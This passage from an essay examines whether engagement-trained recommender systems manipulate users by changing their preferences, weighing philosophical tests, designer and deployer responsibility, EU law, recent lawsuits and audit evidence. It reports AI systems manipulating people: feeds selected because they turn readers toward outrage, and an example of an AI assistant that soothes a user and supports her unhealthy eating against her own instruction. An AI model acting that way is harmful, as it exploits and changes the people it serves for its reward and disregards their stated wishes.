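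Clickbait can deceive a reader without changing her preferences. Suppose a headline promises a recipe, but the story contains none. The reader clicks only because she believes the headline, and afterwards she likes exactly what she liked before. A one-round recommender still has an incentive to show her the story. In a related example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender can show comedy, drama or "addictive" content that everyone watches. The user's preference is set at random at the start and never changes, yet they call the policy of always showing addictive content manipulative. By their test, this policy intends the user to watch, but so does the policy of showing comedies to people who like comedies. The word "addictive" distinguishes the two policies, and the model's equations don't define it.

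Suppose a feed has a button marked "Show me less of this" that only hides the current story. A reader presses it, assumes the feed will improve, and stays. In the decision model, the designers have changed only the environment, e. The philosopher Claudia Mills would reserve "manipulation" for changes to something inside the person, but this case also meets her test because the reader now has a false belief. A model whose only variables are e and θ cannot represent that belief separately, so its division of the state does not match the philosophers' division between a person and her situation.

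A subscription that takes one click to start and an hour to cancel is a less clear case of manipulation, because the customer may understand her position perfectly. She is like the psychiatrist in an example by Joel Rudinow, in which a man fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer to get into hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the man manipulated her, though in a different way than he manipulated the officer, and finds no satisfactory account of the difference.

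As in the boxing example, a feed that picks stories at random can give almost every reader a new taste within a month. If that taste is for outrage, the feed may do more harm than any clickbait. But it isn't manipulative, because it would have picked the same stories if they had no effect on anyone. It becomes manipulative if the company notices that readers with the new taste click more and keeps the random feed for that reason, because the company is then using the stories to change people, even though the stories and their effects are the same.

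Suppose a food site works out that a user wishes he liked mushrooms, and changes his taste without telling him. He approves of the result both before and after the change. If the site did this by showing him excellent mushroom recipes, it exploited no weakness, so Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't apply. If it did so by showing him mushrooms whenever he was lonely and easily comforted, the definition does apply, and he might well resent the method even though he enjoys mushrooms now.

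Manipulation doesn't require preference change, since the clickbait and the button manipulate people without changing their preferences. Preference change isn't sufficient for manipulation either, because the reading list and the random feed change preferences without manipulating anyone. Even a perfectly accurate measurement of θ therefore can't establish that a platform has manipulated its users.

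### Selection as a wrong of its own

Someone who worries about recommenders could accept all of this and object to the platform's reason for choosing its policy, rather than to manipulation. Every story on the outrage feed could be true, have an honest headline and come from a reputable paper. A human editor might have chosen the same ten stories because she thought they were important. No single recommendation would be open to criticism, but the platform would have chosen its policy because that policy turns readers into people who click more, which on this view is wrong in itself.

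A feed that manipulates its readers can't be defended on the grounds that every feed changes its readers somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. Jones uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Unlike the accidental bumps, his isn't innocent, even though it may be no harder.

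Selection by engagement also does not depend on whether a change is good for the reader. Suppose one policy would give her a taste for outrage and have a 0.6 chance of getting a click, while another would give her a taste for science, which she would welcome, and have a 0.5 chance. If all else is equal, training selects outrage. If the probabilities were swapped, it would select science, whatever she thought of either change. This resembles Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, in which the manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the person influenced. The maths system is also selected for changing students, but it is acceptable because its objective measures something they came to learn.

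This reply faces two objections. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and a critic could apply the same test to selection by asking which right the platform infringes if the stories are honest and the reader can leave. The charge would also apply to ordinary commerce. Cafés whose customers acquire a taste for strong coffee outlast other cafés, and few people think that this wrongs anyone. A defender could answer that a platform changes people one at a time, with a detailed record of how each responds, but that is a difference of degree.

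Still, the reply identifies a reasonable complaint. Even if the reader can't point to a lie or lasting damage, she can object that the platform treated what she cares about as one more setting to adjust for clicks. Her complaint depends on the premise about selection, for which there is almost no evidence from real platforms. If a platform did find such evidence, it could address the complaint without trying to keep anyone's tastes fixed, by not counting clicks that come from changes its users say they don't want, though its own feed may have shaped what they say.

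## Who answers for induced preference change

The engineers who built the outrage feed's recommender, the company that runs it, and the reader herself, who kept opening the app, may all have contributed to the change in her preferences. The way the engineers modelled her partly determines how much of that change anyone notices, and so how much anyone has to answer for.

### What the model makes someone justify

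Suppose an engineer compares ten rounds of outrage stories with ten rounds of ordinary ones. If her model includes everything that affects clicks in the "environment", her result shows only that expected clicks rise from 4.0 to 5.5, or by 38%. A faster website could have produced the same result. Because the model doesn't represent changes in the reader separately, nobody has a reason to ask whether the stories affected the reader's preferences.

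If the model has a separate θ and the reader's taste has changed, the same test gives different scores for her initial and final preferences. The outrage policy scores 1.0 by the initial ones and 6.0 by the final ones. The engineer has to say which score should count and which reference policy shows how the reader would otherwise have developed. A manager, a regulator or a court can then ask the engineer to defend both choices.

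Carroll and colleagues describe the choice of objective as normative, and point out that it also implicitly determines which kinds of influence count as good performance. A company that trains on live clicks has made this choice, even if nobody there discussed it.

### "We never modelled preferences"

Carroll and colleagues argue that a system has to model its environment's dynamics implicitly to maximise its reward, and that these dynamics include how users' preferences change. This is their answer to a company that might say its system can't have set out to change preferences because it contains no variable for them.

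The outrage feed can change users' tastes without recording them. Suppose its engineers record only whether the feed has ever shown each account an outrage story. An algorithm that plans three or more rounds ahead will still choose outrage, because the click rates of accounts with and without such a story already include the effect of the change in taste.

The defence is weaker still for a company that chose reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that this method loses much of its theoretical advantage if the state omits users' behaviour, since the policy has to account for later rewards as well as present ones. A company that trains for later rewards usually expects today's recommendations to affect tomorrow's clicks. It may never have considered that they could do so by changing users' tastes, but Russell described that possibility in a popular book in 2019.

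Ignorance can still reduce the blame. A company that intended only to get clicks may not have done wrong deliberately, but it could have been negligent if it should have checked whether its recommendations were changing users' preferences.

Excusing companies for effects they don't know about would also reward them for not measuring those effects. Unless the law requires platforms to measure induced preference change, they can avoid creating documents that could be used against them by not measuring it. In a Los Angeles trial in 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping children and teenagers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026).

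### What each party controlled

On a large social network, the designer and the deployer are usually the same company. They are different when, for example, a newspaper buys its recommender from a software firm.

| Party | Controlled | Did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (the software firm) | What the system records, its default reward and horizon, the tests before sale | The newspaper's stories and readers |
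| Deployer (the newspaper) | The catalogue, any settings it changed, which version it kept | How the training method works |
| User (the reader) | What she clicked on, whether she came back | What the feed offered her, and often how it affected her |

Suppose the firm sells the recommender with a discount factor of 0.5. Ordinary stories then yield 0.8 expected discounted clicks and outrage stories yield 0.7, so the feed shows ordinary stories. The newspaper raises the factor to 0.9 because it wants readers to return more often. Ordinary stories now yield 4.0 and outrage stories yield 5.5, so the feed switches to outrage. The newspaper made the decisive change, but the firm shares responsibility if it knew that a factor above 0.6 would cause this switch and didn't warn the newspaper.

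In this model, the first outrage story changes the reader's taste whether or not she clicks on it, so she could have avoided the change only by staying away. Her later clicks are voluntary, but they reflect the new taste and are poor evidence that she chose to acquire it.

In a harder case from Carroll and colleagues, a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her worries, supports her when she goes back to eating badly, and leaves her truly satisfied. She did not choose an objective that rewarded the soothing, though she may have asked for every meal.

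Platforms often point to the controls they give users, but these transfer responsibility only if people can find and use them. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, reports that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. The researchers also criticised time reminders that young people could easily dismiss. Meta replied that the reminders were meant to leave the decision to young people.

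### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a "provider", who develops an AI system or has one developed, from a "deployer", who uses it professionally. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers both. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

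Since an effect is enough, a company can't escape the prohibition by showing that it only wanted clicks. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm, though it makes an allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that the provider or deployer could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled. The word "purposefully" still makes intent partly relevant. In its guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the Commission considers that a system can meet this condition by learning manipulative techniques in training, even if no person intended it to.

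Article 5(1)(a) does not mention preferences. If the outrage stories have honest headlines and the reader opens them because she now enjoys them, her ability to make an informed decision may be as good as before. A regulator would then struggle to apply the Article, even with perfect evidence that θ had changed. The Article applies more easily to the misleading "Show me less of this" button if an AI system deploys it and someone can prove significant harm, even though the button does not change the reader's tastes.

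Deciding whether a person has taken a decision she "would not otherwise have taken" also requires a reference policy, and the Act does not name one. If the reference is having no feed, nearly every click on a feed is such a decision.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It might suit a case about teenagers better because it requires no manipulative technique, but it also depends on distorted behaviour and significant harm.

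### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommenders more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. A platform could probably satisfy Article 27 by listing watch history, likes and location. Users would still not know whether the training objective counts next month's clicks, which affects whether changing users' preferences can raise the system's training score.

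Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms to assess systemic risks and take reasonable measures against them. The risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public debate, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the assessment must consider the recommender's design. Failing to assess a foreseeable risk is itself a breach, which weakens the unawareness defence. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

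Article 40 lets regulators, and researchers they have vetted, obtain data for studying these risks. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its recommender. But the Article does not let researchers run experiments on the platform, and ordinary logs mix the effects of the recommender learning a user's preferences with the effects of the recommender changing them.

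| Rule | Main requirement | Turns on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No harmful distortion of behaviour by manipulative techniques | Behaviour, and how the person decided |
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | Explain the recommender and, on the largest platforms, offer a version without profiling | Design |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Design and its effects |
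| DSA, Article 40 | Give access to data | Neither: it supplies evidence |

Changing someone's preferences does not by itself breach any of these rules, but it could matter under Article 34 if that is how a feed damages the person's wellbeing.

### The Commission's cases

By late November 2026 the Commission had issued several preliminary findings on feed design, all of which the companies could still contest. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. The proceedings cover addictive design and the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender.

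On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*, a Romanian news report, TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission wanted TikTok to change its basic design, including the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram, and Meta disputes them. A final decision against a company can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Duffy puts the maximum for Meta at more than $12 billion.

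The finding on rabbit holes followed on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can damage mental health when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. A recommender could do this even if users' tastes never changed, by learning what holds their attention.

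*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research which found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. This is evidence about what the feed shows, but the Commission doesn't need to prove that preferences changed, because its complaint is that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk to health. TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how its platform works.

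According to Știrile ProTV, the Commission based its February finding on TikTok's risk reports, its internal data and documents, its answers to information requests, published research and interviews with experts. This evidence may be enough to show that TikTok's risk assessment was poor, but it could show that the recommender changed anyone's tastes only if the internal data included randomised comparisons.

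Dittmer criticises the DSA because enforcement is slow and starts from the platforms' own reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet, as Europe develops two further laws, the proposed Kids Act and Digital Fairness Act. She also suggests basing feeds on preferences that users state expressly. This would reduce profiling, but a user who acquired a taste for outrage from the feed might sincerely state that preference.

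### The American cases

American plaintiffs have also focused on design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused the plaintiff substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The plaintiff, aged 20, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features including autoplay and recommendation algorithms for her depression and body dysmorphia. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded her a total of $6 million.

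In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, followed by YouTube, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Experiments measure average effects, but a verdict about one person needs evidence about that person. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than scientific certainty. In the earlier example of a reader who ignored one outrage story and clicked on the next, there was a 72% chance that the first story had converted her, which would meet the civil standard if the court trusted the model. The Los Angeles jury didn't have to decide whether the plaintiff's tastes had changed, because her claim concerned compulsive use and illness.

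The largest case ended in a settlement. States accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the risks, and the trial began in Oakland in August. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years but denied the allegations. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and the option of a "non-personalized feed" (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). TikTok accepted similar terms with Alabama in September (CBS News, *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*).

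Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's. She also objects that a private settlement can achieve the same result as many proposed state laws that the First Amendment bars, without giving the affected users, including children, a chance to challenge the settlement.

Other cases continue. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that Florida refused to settle with Meta, and that a judge in New Mexico ordered safety measures including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The article counts about 1,200 active cases brought by school districts. On 21 November, NTV's *YouTube'dan öğrenci bağımlılığı davalarında 3 milyar dolarlık uzlaşma* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay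 school districts about $3 billion. Most of the districts and a federal judge still had to approve the deal, and the suits against Meta, Snap and TikTok were continuing.

A non-personalised feed could also help researchers, because it is a reference policy on a real platform. But the teenagers who choose it will differ from those who don't, so someone would have to assign the two feeds at random to measure what personalisation does to people's tastes.

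### What an auditor would need

Each premise in the argument about manipulation calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy changed users' preferences | A randomised reference group, and the same menu for both groups afterwards |
| The platform gained from the change | The definition of the reward, and both groups' later rewards |
| Training or managers selected the policy for that gain | The recorded state, the training horizon, how managers compared candidates, and a policy retrained without the influence |
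| Users did not know, or would object | What the platform told them, and their answers to questions about the change |
| The change harmed them | Measures from outside the platform, such as sleep, health and schoolwork |

The horizon has to cover every process that selects a policy, including managers' choices between rankers, so the auditor needs the launch records as well as the training code. She also needs the recorded state so that she can check it for proxies for users' tastes.

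Measurements taken outside the platform can reveal harm. They can also show whether a reader's new taste persists on other sites or exists only where the feed supplies the stories.

Retraining is the most direct test of selection. The auditor trains a second policy in the same way as the first, but prevents recommendations from affecting later rewards through their effect on users. One way is to replace each reader's later click rate in training with the rate among similar readers in the randomised reference group, who have the same catalogue but have seen only ordinary stories.

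If outrage changes taste in the three-round outrage feed, the reference group clicks on outrage with probability 0.1. Showing outrage in all three rounds then scores 0.3 and showing ordinary stories scores 1.2, so the retrained policy shows ordinary stories. The deployed policy shows outrage, and this difference is evidence that training selected outrage because it changes readers. If the catalogue has changed instead, the reference group also clicks on the improved outrage stories with probability 0.6. Showing outrage in all three rounds still scores 1.3, so both policies show it.

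Like the experiments on real feeds, this test can't distinguish a new taste from a new belief or habit, and its results would be misleading if one group's clicks affected the other group's feed.

Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor will assess how the company implements the safety features and how effective they are, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). NPR reports that the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", which might include much of the evidence in the table. But an auditor can find that a time limit works without learning whether the ranking policy changes what teenagers like.

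### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The reference group need not be expensive, though platforms can object to the overall cost. If the outrage feed gives ordinary stories to 1% of its readers for ten rounds, it loses 1.5 clicks for each of them, or 0.27% of its total clicks. In the slower variant, where 2% of the remaining readers acquire a taste for outrage each week, a seven-week trial would need about 410 new readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect from one test click each. Retraining costs more, since a platform might have to train a very large model several times. An auditor could use a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the deployed one.

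Privacy is a more serious objection. An estimate of θ may reveal someone's politics or state of mind, and linking it to her sleep or medical records makes a leak more harmful. Auditors can avoid some of this risk by working with averages, since the average-belief test doesn't involve judging any one person. They could recruit volunteers for the outside measures, as Gauthier and colleagues did for their experiment on X. Volunteers may differ from other users, and consent is a harder question for teenagers, who are the subject of most of the lawsuits.

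Companies also treat reward formulas and training methods as trade secrets, and publishing them could help spammers. If a data request from vetted researchers would expose confidential information, Article 40 of the DSA lets the platform ask regulators to amend it, provided the platform proposes another way to supply suitable data. An auditor bound by a duty of confidentiality could inspect the code and retrain the policy on the company's computers, though outsiders would have to trust the auditor's conclusions.

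The experiment on X shows that outsiders can find out whether a feed changes people without access to the company's confidential information. But an auditor needs that information to show that the company selected the policy because of the change.
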